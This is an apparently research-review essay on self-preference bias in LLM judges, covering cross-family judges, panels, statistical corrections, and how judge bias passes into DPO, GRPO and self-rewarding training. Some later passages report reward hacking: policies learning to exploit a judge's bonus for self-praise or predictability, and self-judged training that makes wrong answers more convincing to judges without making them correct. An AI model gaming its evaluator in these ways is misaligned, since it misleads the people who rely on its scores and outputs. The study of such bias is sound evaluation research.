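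Using a judge from a third family does not ensure equal treatment of the two families being compared. A judge's extra support sums to zero across all the candidates, so if the Llama judge favours Llama, the other families must lose support on average, but not necessarily by the same amount. Llama's answers may resemble Qwen's more than Yi's, and Yi might then account for most of the loss.

Goel and colleagues linked higher marks to overlap between the mistakes of the judge and those of the model it grades. This overlap varies in degree and can occur between models from different families, so a judge may favour a model from another developer if the two make similar mistakes.

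For example, the table shows three models from the customer-service study, each at whichever of its two settings completed more tasks. The ranks are out of 25 agents.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Rank by tasks completed | Rank from Claude Opus 4.8 | Rank from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 12 | 12 | 4 |

In a comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with Qwen3-235B, the cross-family rule would exclude the Claude judge and allow GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.5 ranked the Qwen agent five places above the Claude agent, even though the Claude agent completed 87% of its tasks and the Qwen agent 59%. The Claude judge correctly ranked the Claude agent higher. The two judges disagreed on this pair although their rankings of all 25 agents had a correlation of 0.92.

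Nobody has tested why GPT-5.5 rated the Qwen agent so highly. It may have found something familiar in the agent's messages. In the authorship experiments by Desai and colleagues, models often mistook text by newer Qwen models for GPT's, but that doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was responding to the same resemblance here. Familiarity with GPT's style cannot explain why Claude Opus 4.8 ranked GPT-5.4 second, five places above its position by tasks completed. Claude may have rated this rival family's agent highly for some quality of service that the success measure missed.

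An evaluator can check for such problems before relying on a new judge. Where the judge's token probabilities are available, Awuni and colleagues suggest recording how predictable each candidate's answers are to the judge. If Qwen's answers are much more predictable to a Llama judge than Yi's, the judge's verdicts should be checked more closely, whether or not predictability is the cause of the bias. Goel and colleagues' approach suggests also giving the judge and both candidates the same questions with known answers, to see which candidate's mistakes overlap more with the judge's. Neither check proves that a judge is biased or fair, but either could help an evaluator choose between two outside judges. A more direct test is to give both judges a sample of answers that people have already compared, and see which judge agrees with those people more often.

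## What it costs to exclude the strongest judge

The strongest judge available often belongs to a candidate's family, and excluding it to reduce self-preference can introduce other errors. In Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension test, DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge overall than Llama-4-Scout. But on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, it was less accurate than Scout and Llama-4-Maverick. Its verdicts also gave its own answers a win rate of 73%, when the true rate was 66%. Mahbub and Feng suggest excluding a model from judging its own answers.

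The comparison may make DeepSeek look worse than it is, because each judge was tested on the questions it had got wrong itself, and DeepSeek's were probably harder than Scout's. Whether replacing DeepSeek would help depends on how well Scout judges the pairs that DeepSeek gets wrong, and on how many extra mistakes Scout makes on the rest.

### A break-even rule

Let p be the share of pairs in which the strong judge's own answer is the worse one. Suppose the judge votes wrongly in a share $e_H$ of those pairs and in a share $e_L$ of all the others, while an outside judge votes wrongly in a share $e_O$ of all pairs. The strong judge's total error is $p\,e_H + (1-p)\,e_L$. If $e_H$ is larger than $e_L$, excluding this judge lowers the total error when

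$$p > \frac{e_O - e_L}{e_H - e_L}$$

With invented rates of 60% for $e_H$, 5% for $e_L$ and 20% for $e_O$, the threshold is 0.15/0.55, or 27%. If the strong judge's answers are worse in 35% of pairs, its total error rate is 24%, so the outside judge is the better choice. If they are worse in only 20% of pairs, its total error rate is 16%, and excluding it adds mistakes, even though it misjudges most of the pairs in which its own answer is worse. So the better a model is at the task, the weaker the case for excluding it because of self-preference.

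The outside judge's error rate must be measured on the same pairs, because questions that the strong model got wrong are probably hard for other models too. If the outside judge votes wrongly in 45% of those pairs and 15% of the rest, replacing the strong judge lowers the error rate by 15 points on the hard pairs and raises it by 10 points on the others. The threshold therefore rises to 10/(10 + 15), or 40%.

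DeepSeek's two win rates are not enough to apply the rule. If both cover the same pairs, its answer was worse in 34% of them, and the 7-point excess is the votes it wrongly gave itself minus the votes it wrongly withheld:

$$0.34\,e_H - 0.66\,e_L = 0.07$$

Many pairs of error rates fit this equation. With $e_L$ at 5%, $e_H$ is about 30% and the total error is 14%. With $e_L$ at 15%, $e_H$ is about 50% and the total error is 27%. An outside judge with a 20% error rate would be worse than DeepSeek in the first case and better in the second.

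### Random mistakes and biased mistakes

The break-even rule counts every mistake equally. For a ranking, it also matters whether the mistakes favour one candidate. Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer with the same probability ε whichever candidate deserves to win. A candidate whose answers are better in a share w of pairs then gets a measured win rate of

$$w' = (1-\varepsilon)\,w + \varepsilon\,(1-w) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

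With a random error rate ε of 20%, a true win rate of 60% becomes 56%, and 45% becomes 47%. Random error moves every win rate towards 50% but keeps them in the same order, as long as ε is below 50%.

Self-preference can lead a judge to rank its own model above a better one, even when its total error is lower than an outside judge's. Suppose a strong judge's answers are better than a rival's in 45% of pairs. It votes wrongly in 30% of the pairs where its own answer is worse and in 2% of the pairs where it is better. Its total error is 17%, but it gives itself a win rate of 60.6%. An outside judge with a random error of 20% gives the same answers a win rate of 47% and picks the right winner. At these error rates, the strong judge has the lower total error unless its answers are worse in more than 64% of pairs, so an evaluator who looked only at total error would keep it and publish the wrong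 ranking.

Random error increases the number of comparisons needed. Near a tie, a win rate measured on n pairs has a standard error of about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. A judge with error rate ε multiplies the gap between the win rate and 50% by 1 − 2ε, so the number of pairs needed to detect it grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. Going from 10% to 20% error therefore requires (0.8/0.6)², or about 1.8, times as many pairs. If the true win rate is 55%, the expected measured rate is two standard errors above 50% at 400 pairs with a perfect judge, 625 with 10% error and about 1,100 with 20%.

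The extra pairs should come from new questions, because a judge given the same pair again will often repeat its mistake. Extra pairs don't reduce bias, so they would only make the strong judge's 60.6% look more certain.

Real outside judges' mistakes are not purely random, and swapping the order of the answers can expose some of the pattern. If a judge has a stable preference and departs from it at random, independently each time, swapping the order will reverse its verdict in at most half of all pairs. The Gemma judge's reversal rate was 78.8%. Awuni and colleagues calculate that a judge would reach that rate if it ignored the content and chose the first answer about 88% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this bias but leaves fewer pairs that separate the candidates.

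Switching to a judge from another family can leave other biases in place. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five LLM judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, four judges chose markdown between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A judge from a different family than both candidates could still rank them wrongly if one uses more formatting than the other.

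### How much accuracy is at stake, and at what price

Excluding the strongest judge need not reduce accuracy much. Soumik also compared the five judges' verdicts with human preferences on 400 pairs of chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced model, agreed with the human label on 71.0% of pairs, at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 69.5%, at about $0.015. The margin of error is about five points either way, so neither judge is clearly more accurate.

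Both judges reached these figures by scoring five criteria, reasoning step by step and judging each pair in both orders. This procedure improved Claude's agreement by 11.5 points and Gemini's by 7.5, far more than the gap between the two judges. Gemini costs a fifteenth as much, so an evaluator could buy 1.8 times as many verdicts from it for about an eighth of what Claude would cost. Both models date from 2025, though, so the prices and the small gap may not hold for newer judges.

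The most capable judges are not always the most biased. When Yang and colleagues gave 20 judges 100 pairs with a clear quality difference, 13 of them chose correctly in 81 to 87 pairs, a spread that could be due to chance. Their self-preference varied far more. On pairs of equal quality, LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer 31 percentage points more often than it chose a comparable answer by another model. The difference was 2 points for DeepSeek-V3-0324, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 23 points less often. An evaluator can therefore look for a less biased judge without giving up much accuracy, at least on easy pairs. Harder pairs might show larger differences in accuracy among the 13 judges.

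Chen and colleagues found that the models best at a task are generally also the best at judging it, but there are exceptions. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on conversations with users in crisis. LLM judges checked each reply against criteria that clinicians wrote for that conversation, such as whether it named a suitable crisis service. Of all 455 possible three-judge panels from the pool of candidate judges, the one that agreed best with clinicians' own labels on 75 conversations consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Yet Maverick's own replies scored lowest of all 25 models, meeting 41.2% of the weighted criteria. A model may not need to be good at a task to judge it if it has detailed criteria to check against.

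### Panels as a compromise

A panel lets an evaluator keep a strong judge while limiting its influence. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed panels as an alternative to GPT-4, which was then the usual judge. Their panel combined three smaller models from different families: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. For factual questions, the judges voted on whether an answer matched a reference answer. For chatbot conversations, the panel averaged the judges' scores.

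The panel agreed with human graders better than GPT-4 did on all three sets of single-step questions. On Natural Questions, one of the three, the panel's agreement was 0.763 and GPT-4's was 0.627, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The panel also cost a seventh to an eighth as much. In the chatbot ranking, GPT-4 placed another version of GPT-4 second, while human voters placed it fourth. The panel's ranking was closer to the human one overall.

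These results are little help in judging the effect of excluding a stronger judge, because each of the three small models beat GPT-4 on Natural Questions even when used alone. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was bringing in outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its agreement rose to 0.725, about level with GPT-3.5. They left mathematics and reasoning, where a strong judge's ability should matter more, to later work.

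A panel reduces the effect of a bias that only one member has. If one of three judges scores its own family 0.3 points too high, the average rises by only 0.1. In a majority vote, the biased judge decides the outcome only when the other two disagree. But a panel cannot remove mistakes that its members share.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how many mistakes they do share. Nine judges from seven families decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, on items that 100 people had each labelled. Kohli took the majority human label as correct and calculated the correlation between each pair of judges' mistakes. If k is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ the average correlation, the panel is worth

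$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

The table compares the panel's accuracy with that of its best member, and with the accuracy nine judges would reach if their mistakes were independent. SNLI and AlphaNLI are similar reasoning tasks, while in RewardBench the judge picks the better of two answers.

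| Task | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Panel if mistakes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a statistical model of each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap to the last column. But an evaluator needs correct labels to know which judge is best, and the best judge differed between datasets (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI). Without labels, a panel at least protects against relying on a bad judge.

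Choosing judges from different families did little to make their errors independent. The average correlation between two judges' errors was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best judge from each family was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel. In the three reasoning tasks, the judges answered questions about short texts rather than about rival models' answers, so these correlations measure shared errors and not family favouritism. A panel equivalent to two independent votes can still dilute one member's preference for its own family.

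Excluding a strong judge from a panel also tends to hurt accuracy less when the judges share mistakes. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points, presumably because Claude and GPT-4o made many of the same mistakes. Removing Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge on that dataset, lowered the panel's accuracy.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found the same pattern in a larger pool. By Kohli's kind of measure, all 32 judges together were worth about two votes. But the researchers could make panels of the five or seven most accurate judges more diverse, and raise their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, by replacing one or two members. The judges they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. They used correct labels to find these swaps, so an evaluator would need a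 labelled sample to find similar ones.

### Changing the panel changes the winners

Awuni and colleagues measured how often changing the judges on a panel changes the winner of a comparison. They used a balanced panel, with one judge from each of the four families, as the reference. When one judge on the panel shared a family with one of the two candidates, 18.5% of outcomes differed from the reference (95% confidence interval 16.4% to 20.8%). Removing one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes, depending on which family was removed.

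The reference is itself a panel of LLM judges, so a changed outcome isn't necessarily wrong. Some changes also have causes other than favouritism. Gemma alone disagreed with the reference on 58.3% of comparisons, compared with 22.1% for Qwen alone, and Awuni and colleagues attribute much of Gemma's figure to its tendency to choose the first answer. The results are a reason to report how the winners change with the panel, but they don't show which panel to trust.

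The cleanest solution is a panel with no judge from the same family as any candidate. On a large leaderboard, this may leave few good judges. For example, the 25 models in *DistressBench* come from ten developers, including the developers of all three judges. An evaluator can instead exclude a judge only when the candidate under test is from its family. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, follows this principle by allowing no judge from the candidate's vendor on the panel.

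If no judge scores candidates from its own family, different candidates face different judges. Suppose one judge finds that every candidate meets 60% of the criteria, a second finds 70% and a third finds 80%. A candidate with no relatives on the panel gets the average, 70%. A candidate from the strictest judge's family loses that judge's score and gets 75%, and one from the most lenient judge's family gets 65%. The scores differ by up to ten points even though the three candidates are equally good and no judge is biased towards its family.

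An evaluator can reduce this problem by adjusting for each judge's strictness before averaging, or by using pairwise comparisons and excluding judges from both candidates' families, so that the same judges assess both candidates. But noisier panels still pull win rates closer to 50%, so win rates from different panels are not fully comparable.

Giving every candidate the same judges avoids the problem, and a second panel can then be used to test the ranking. Rein and colleagues did this with a second panel that shared no judges with the first, and the two rankings correlated at 0.996. This suggests that the ranking did not depend on which judges they chose, but the comparison would not reveal a family preference common to both panels.

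Keeping a judge from the candidate's model family on the panel lets researchers compare its votes with those of the other judges. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three judges decided whether an AI reviewer had detected a known error in a scientific paper. If the judge from the reviewer's family dissented as often as the others, it should have been the lone dissenter in a third of the split votes. It was the lone dissenter in 25.2% of 107 splits on astrophysics papers and 23.2% of 108 on machine-learning papers.

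A low overall rate of dissent does not rule out favouritism, because a biased judge would dissent more often when the other two voted "not detected" and less often when they voted "detected". But in a direct comparison on the astrophysics papers, detection rates differed by only about one percentage point, and the difference went against the judge's own family. The task also depends little on the judge's taste.

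### Ways to keep the strong judge

If no outside judge is good enough, the evaluator can try to make the strong judge fairer. One way is structured prompting. Yang and colleagues tested a five-criteria comparison meant to stop one familiar feature, such as a formatting habit, from influencing the whole verdict. It reduced bias by an average of 31.5% across four judges with strong self-preference.

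Much of that average comes from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three judges' bias fell by less than a fifth on average. LongCat still consistently chose its own answer about 9 percentage points more often than the baseline, above the 8 points that Yang and colleagues treat as substantial. The method needs no retraining and no outside judge, but the longer verdicts cost more. Simply asking a judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly. Structured prompting is worth trying when the strong judge has to be kept, but these results don't justify relying on it alone.

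Another option is to leave the verdicts alone and correct the win rates afterwards. If human labels reveal how often the judge errs for and against itself, the evaluator can work back from the win rate r that it gives its own answers to the true win rate w:

$$w = \frac{r - e_H}{1 - e_H - e_L}$$

In the earlier example, the strong judge gave itself 60.6%, with $e_H$ at 30% and $e_L$ at 2%. The formula returns 0.306/0.68, or 45%, the true figure. The regression that Spiliopoulou and colleagues fitted to human ratings can correct scores in the same way.

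The difficulty is getting enough labels. If the evaluator estimates $e_H$ from 50 labelled pairs in which the judge's own answer is worse, the standard error is about 6.5 points. Moving $e_H$ up or down by that much puts the corrected win rate between 39% and 50%. The correction would remove the false lead but leave some doubt about whether the model is behind.

There is also a theoretical limit on how many human labels a judge can save. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that, when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can more than halve the human-labelled data needed. This limit applies to a model that judges its own answers.

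Correction also works only on averages. It can fix a model's place on a leaderboard but cannot identify which verdicts were wrong, so it is less useful for building preference data, where each verdict decides which of two answers is included.

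## How self-preference enters a training reward

In RLAIF, the answers that the judge scores change during training because the policy keeps writing new ones. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes how a reward that is accurate on a fixed benchmark can still fail, because the policy drifts to new kinds of answers and may find some that the reward overrates. In the paper's own runs, however, the average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, based on a comparison of all 25,600 answers per run with an answer key.

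Evaluators usually compare different models, while many training methods compare several answers from one model. When all the answers come from one model, a judge's preference for its own family matters only if it favours some of those answers over others.

### Preference training on answers from several models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. It needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it minimises

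$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

$y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the policy gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability a frozen reference copy of the model gives it, so each fraction measures how much more likely training has made that answer. The loss falls as the preferred answer's fraction rises relative to the rejected one's. The smaller β is, the further the policy has to move to fit the labels.

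Suppose 10,000 pairs each contain one answer from a Qwen model and one from another family, and the two sides are equally good overall. An unbiased judge would prefer Qwen's answer in about 5,000 pairs. With the 6.7-point lift that Awuni and colleagues measured, a Qwen judge would prefer it in about 5,670. The 670 extra wins would push the policy towards Qwen's answer instead of away from it, so Qwen would have 5,670 − 4,330 = 1,340 more wins than losses.

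The effect on the policy could be much larger than 6.7 points. Suppose the family's style is the only thing that separates preferred answers from rejected ones. A policy that fitted the labels exactly would multiply its odds of writing in Qwen's style by

$$\left(\frac{0.567}{0.433}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, a common setting, that is about 15. A policy that started by using both styles equally often would end up using Qwen's 94% of the time. This is an extreme case, because real training usually stops well short of an exact fit and answers differ in quality. The labels would have the same effect on a Llama policy as on a Qwen policy.

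All three remedies apply here much as they do in evaluation, because the judge is still comparing finished answers by different models. Paraphrasing raises a new choice between training the policy on the original answers and training it on the paraphrased ones. Training on the originals uses labels for texts the judge never read, while training on the paraphrases also teaches the policy the paraphraser's style.

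### Group-based training on one policy's answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt from the current policy. The judge scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average score to get that answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose, again as an illustration, that an unbiased judge would give four answers 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. The average is 0.55, so the advantages are +0.25, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.25. Now suppose that the judge adds 0.1 to every answer from its own family, and the policy belongs to that family. The rewards become 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the average rises to 0.65, and the advantages stay exactly the same. For any constant bonus c,

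$$(r_i + c) - (\bar r + c) = r_i - \bar r$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer i and $\bar r$ is the group's average. A judge could therefore show a strong same-family preference in an evaluation without passing any of it on to the policy.

The bonus no longer cancels out if the judge turns its scores into a pass or a fail. If the pass mark is 0.65, only the first answer passes without the bonus. Adding the bonus makes the second answer pass too, which raises its advantage from −0.25 to +0.5. A maximum score causes a similar problem, because a bonus that pushes several good answers to the maximum erases the differences between them.

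A bonus that varies from answer to answer does not cancel either. Suppose the judge's score is an answer's quality plus 0.2 times the average log-probability the judge assigns to the answer's tokens. Log-probabilities are negative, and values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

| Quality | Log-probability | Reward | Advantage without bias | Advantage with bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −1.0 | 0.60 | +0.250 | +0.255 |
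| 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.32 | +0.050 | −0.025 |
| 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.36 | −0.050 | +0.015 |
| 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.10 | −0.250 | −0.245 |

The second answer is better than the third, but the third gets the higher reward because the judge assigns it a higher log-probability. Their advantages also change sign, so training makes the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely. The order flips whenever the weight times the gap in log-probability exceeds the gap in quality. Here the weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the gap in quality is 0.1.

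The values −1.4 and −0.7 are close to the averages that Awuni and colleagues found for text from other families and from the judge's own family, respectively. Two answers from a single policy probably differ by less than these averages do, and nobody has measured the weight of 0.2. In practice, the bias may therefore reverse the judge's preference only when the two answers would otherwise score nearly the same.

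Self-preference can still have a large effect when answers are close in quality, because GRPO in its usual form also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers are equally good and differ only in predictability, the division cancels the weight on predictability. A weight of 0.002 then gives the most predictable answer the same large advantage as a weight of 0.2. Judges that give whole-number marks would avoid some of this by scoring such answers the same.

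A policy can learn to earn a bonus only if some of its answers already get more of it than others. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with GRPO in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They modeled a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, then added a bonus of 0.5 for a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two it produced the feature too rarely to discover the bonus. A bonus for predictability would be easier to discover, because answers vary in predictability from the first training step.

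### When policy and judge are the same model

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to judge them. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written answers and examples of judging. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer out of 5 three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed a preference pair for DPO. The improved model then repeated the process once, so the second round had a slightly different judge.

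Yuan and colleagues trained a model on its own judgments. Over two rounds of DPO, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 20.44%, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. The average length of its answers also grew, from 1,092 to 2,552. Yuan and colleagues noted that length might explain part of the gain in win rate, and left open whether the model could learn to exploit its own judging.

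The model wrote all four answers, so a constant bonus for its own work would have cancelled out. Self-preference could have affected training only by favouring some of its answers over others, for example the ones most predictable to it.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse the extreme case, in which the reward for an answer is the log-probability the model gives it, so the reward depends only on how predictable the model finds the answer. Suppose the model has only two possible answers to a question and gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. At one setting of the training strength, each round squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. The first answer's probability rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, whether or not that answer is better.

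Fu and colleagues think self-rewarding works because of this growing certainty. They prove that the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds, and they cite experiments in which such rewards outperformed trained reward models on reasoning tasks. Greater certainty does help if the model's most likely answer is usually right. But in their analysis of a single round, they define failure as the model giving its most likely answer a probability of 50% or less, so a model that became certain of a wrong answer would count as a success.

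### What later work found about drift

Longer answers account for part of the apparent progress. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of self-rewarding with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%, while its answers nearly doubled in length. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 23.52% to 26.74% in the first round, then fell to 24.01% by the third.

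*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) counters this growth in length by choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers and rejecting the longest of the low-scoring ones. With that rule, the length-adjusted win rate of a self-rewarding Llama-3-8B rose in all four rounds, from 25.47% to 35.49%, though the last round added less than a point. So a self-rewarding model's win rate does not have to fall after the first round. The growth in length is weak evidence of self-preference, because judges often favour long answers whoever wrote them.

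Other failures come from unreliable judging. Zhou and colleagues compared a model's preferences when prompted as a judge with those implied by how much DPO had raised the probability it assigned to each answer. The two disagreed on about half of the pairs, the rate expected by chance.

In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) used the second kind of preference as the reward and found that this harmed weaker models more. The average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on five tests fell from 49.35% to 48.00% after one round and to 40.08% after two. Llama 3 barely changed, going from 80.24% to 80.99% and then 80.71%. Wang and colleagues suspect that bias builds up because the model has to choose between answers of similar quality and then trains on those choices as if they were certain. When they gave less weight to rankings that had changed since the previous round, which required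 no outside judge, Llama 2 finished at 50.51% and Llama 3 at 83.37%.

Such close choices may become more common as training goes on. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's best and worst answers both improve, which narrows the gap between them and weakens the training signal. A bias of constant size would then decide more of the labels. In the earlier illustration, a predictability bonus of 0.14 reversed a quality gap of 0.1 but would not have reversed a gap of 0.2.

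The judge can also change along with the policy. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the model was also trained as a judge, using its own evaluations of its judgments. After two rounds, the average score it gave to the original model's answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left less room to distinguish good answers from better ones. Self-rewarding without this extra training may not inflate scores in the same way.

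None of these experiments separates self-preference from length bias, noise or poor judging. To do that, researchers would have to train the same policy with equally accurate judges that differ in how closely they are related to it.

### What the remedies can change during training

No published experiment appears to have tested masking or paraphrasing during a training run, so the claims below about these two remedies are inferences from how they work.

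Hiding names should matter less in GRPO than in a comparison of different models. Every answer in a group has the same author, so a label that raised all the scores equally would cancel out. Leaving labels out would still avoid the pass-mark problem. Cues that the policy writes itself are harder to handle. If the judge gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the policy's name or used a typical opening phrase, training would make those features more common. A filter for known names would catch the name but not the opening phrase.

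Rewording each answer before the judge scores it would remove much of the reward for style, including good style. Suppose the policy writes one clear explanation and one rambling explanation with the same content. If the rewriter turns both into the same plain paragraph, they earn the same reward, and training does not favor the clear one. The policy's answers might even become harder to read over time, since the rewriter would tidy them before scoring. The rewriter could also correct a mistake, and the policy would then earn a reward for an answer it did not give.

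If the policy and the judge make the same mistake and the rewriter doesn't correct it, the answer would still earn full marks, so the policy would learn the mistake. Paraphrasing would also add one model call per answer, or 25,600 calls in a run the size of those in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*.

Tests on fixed answers poorly predict how well either kind of masking would work during training. Mahbub and Feng replaced two words in answers from models that had never trained against that edit. A policy in training gets a higher reward for any favoured feature that remains after the edit, so it would gradually produce more of those features. An edit that hides 90% of the bias at the start of training might hide much less after thousands of updates. Researchers would need to repeat the test on answers from later stages of training.

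**A cross-family judge** changes the direction of the bias but may not remove it. In the earlier example, the model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%. Suppose the answers are equally good, and the reward uses the log-probabilities of an outside judge, which gives them 40% and 60%, instead of the model's own. The first answer's share now falls to 50%, then 40%, then 31%. The policy drifts towards the outside judge's habits instead of its own, still with no gain in quality.

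If the outside judge shares the policy's 60–40 preference, the first answer's probability still rises, but only to 84% after three rounds instead of 96%. The rise is smaller because the outside judge stays fixed, while a model that judges itself becomes more biased as its probabilities change. A fixed copy of the original model would slow the drift just as much, so this part of the benefit comes from freezing the judge, not from changing its family.

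A judge from another model family may also accept the same persuasive mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that self-judged training raised the share of answers the judge passed from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20, and that judges from other families also accepted more of the resulting wrong answers.

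## Training experiments with judges from the same and from other families

In a training run, a model from another family can serve as the training judge and supply the reward, which should keep the policy from learning a bias. It can also serve as a reference judge that scores some of the policy's answers at intervals, without affecting the training. These scores should reveal whether the policy has learned a bias.

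No published training run seems to measure directly whether a judge's self-preference changes the policy. The closest experiments, all from 2026, test whether a policy picks up an unrelated preference from its judge and whether it learns to win approval for bad answers.

### Passing a judge's preference to the policy

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a judge's preference can pass to a policy that never sees text written by the judge. The policies were Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, and in the main experiment each policy's judge was a copy of the same model. The experimenters gave the judge a favourite animal, either by fine-tuning it or by adding a standing instruction such as "You love elephants". The policy then wrote lists of numbers or made-up words, which could not include the animals' names. The reward was the log-probability the judge assigned to the list, rather than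 a verdict from the judge.

Each run had a twin with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that favoured a different animal, such as the tiger. Let B be the average log-probability that a policy gives to "elephant" minus the one it gives to "tiger", over 40 questions about favourite animals. After 80 steps of GRPO, the experimenters calculated

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta B_{\text{elephant judge}} - \Delta B_{\text{tiger judge}}\right)$$

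where ΔB is the change in B during a run. Anything that both policies learned, such as the format of the lists, cancels out. A positive S means that the policies moved towards their judges' favourites.

With copies as judges, S was reliably positive in 18 of 46 settings, each a combination of policy, type of list, pair of animals and way of creating the preference. The effects were small. An S of 0.035 means the odds of "elephant" over "tiger" differ by about 7% between the two policies. The experimenters also sampled full answers in twelve settings. The animal the policy named shifted in two of them, but neither shift was significant after correction for the number of tests.

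To check the cause in two of the settings, they scored every list with both judges and rewarded both runs with the average score. The policies changed as much as before, but S fell from 0.073 to −0.034 in one setting and from 0.089 to 0.004 in the other. The policies had therefore acquired the preference through the small difference between the two judges' scores.

The experimenters then swapped the judges, so that Qwen judged the Llama policy and Llama judged the Qwen policy. No setting met the standard for a reliable effect, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges of 8 billion parameters, half of them from the policy's own family.

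The count of 18 against zero exaggerates the difference, because the cross-family comparison used only eight pairs of runs per setting, while each of the 18 positive results used at least 16. With eight pairs, the lowest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.008, which is too high for one setting to pass a correction for 46 tests on its own. Comparing averages over the same starting seeds is fairer. S averaged 0.013 to 0.014 with copies as judges and 0.002 to 0.003 with judges from the other family. The difference is clear when more precise settings get more weight (0.010, 95% confidence interval 0.006 to 0.014), but with equal weights the interval just includes zero.

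The outside judges' scores showed the preference in 45 of the 46 settings, but it favoured different lists from those the policy's own model would have favoured, with a correlation of at most 0.12. Larger judges from the same family did no better than outsiders. This kind of transfer therefore depended on the judge and the policy being the same model, not just members of the same family. Self-preference seems to work differently, since the medical results of Ansari and colleagues imply that a sibling model favours an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it does.

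A judge's scores can initially push a policy towards a preference that it does not end up learning. In one setting, a Qwen policy wrote lists of numbers, and the animals were the warbler and the slug. Llama judges supplied the reward, and the experimenters then had Qwen judges score the same lists. At first, the Qwen judges' scores would have pushed the policy towards the judge's favourite in all 16 runs, while the Llama judges' scores pushed it the other way in 13 of 16. The policies trained with Llama judges did not acquire the opposite preference, though. Their S was +0.005, compared with +0.036 for policies trained with Qwen judges. The effect of the scores changed as the policies changed, and by the end of training the Llama judges' scores pushed towards the favourite in 12 of 16 runs.

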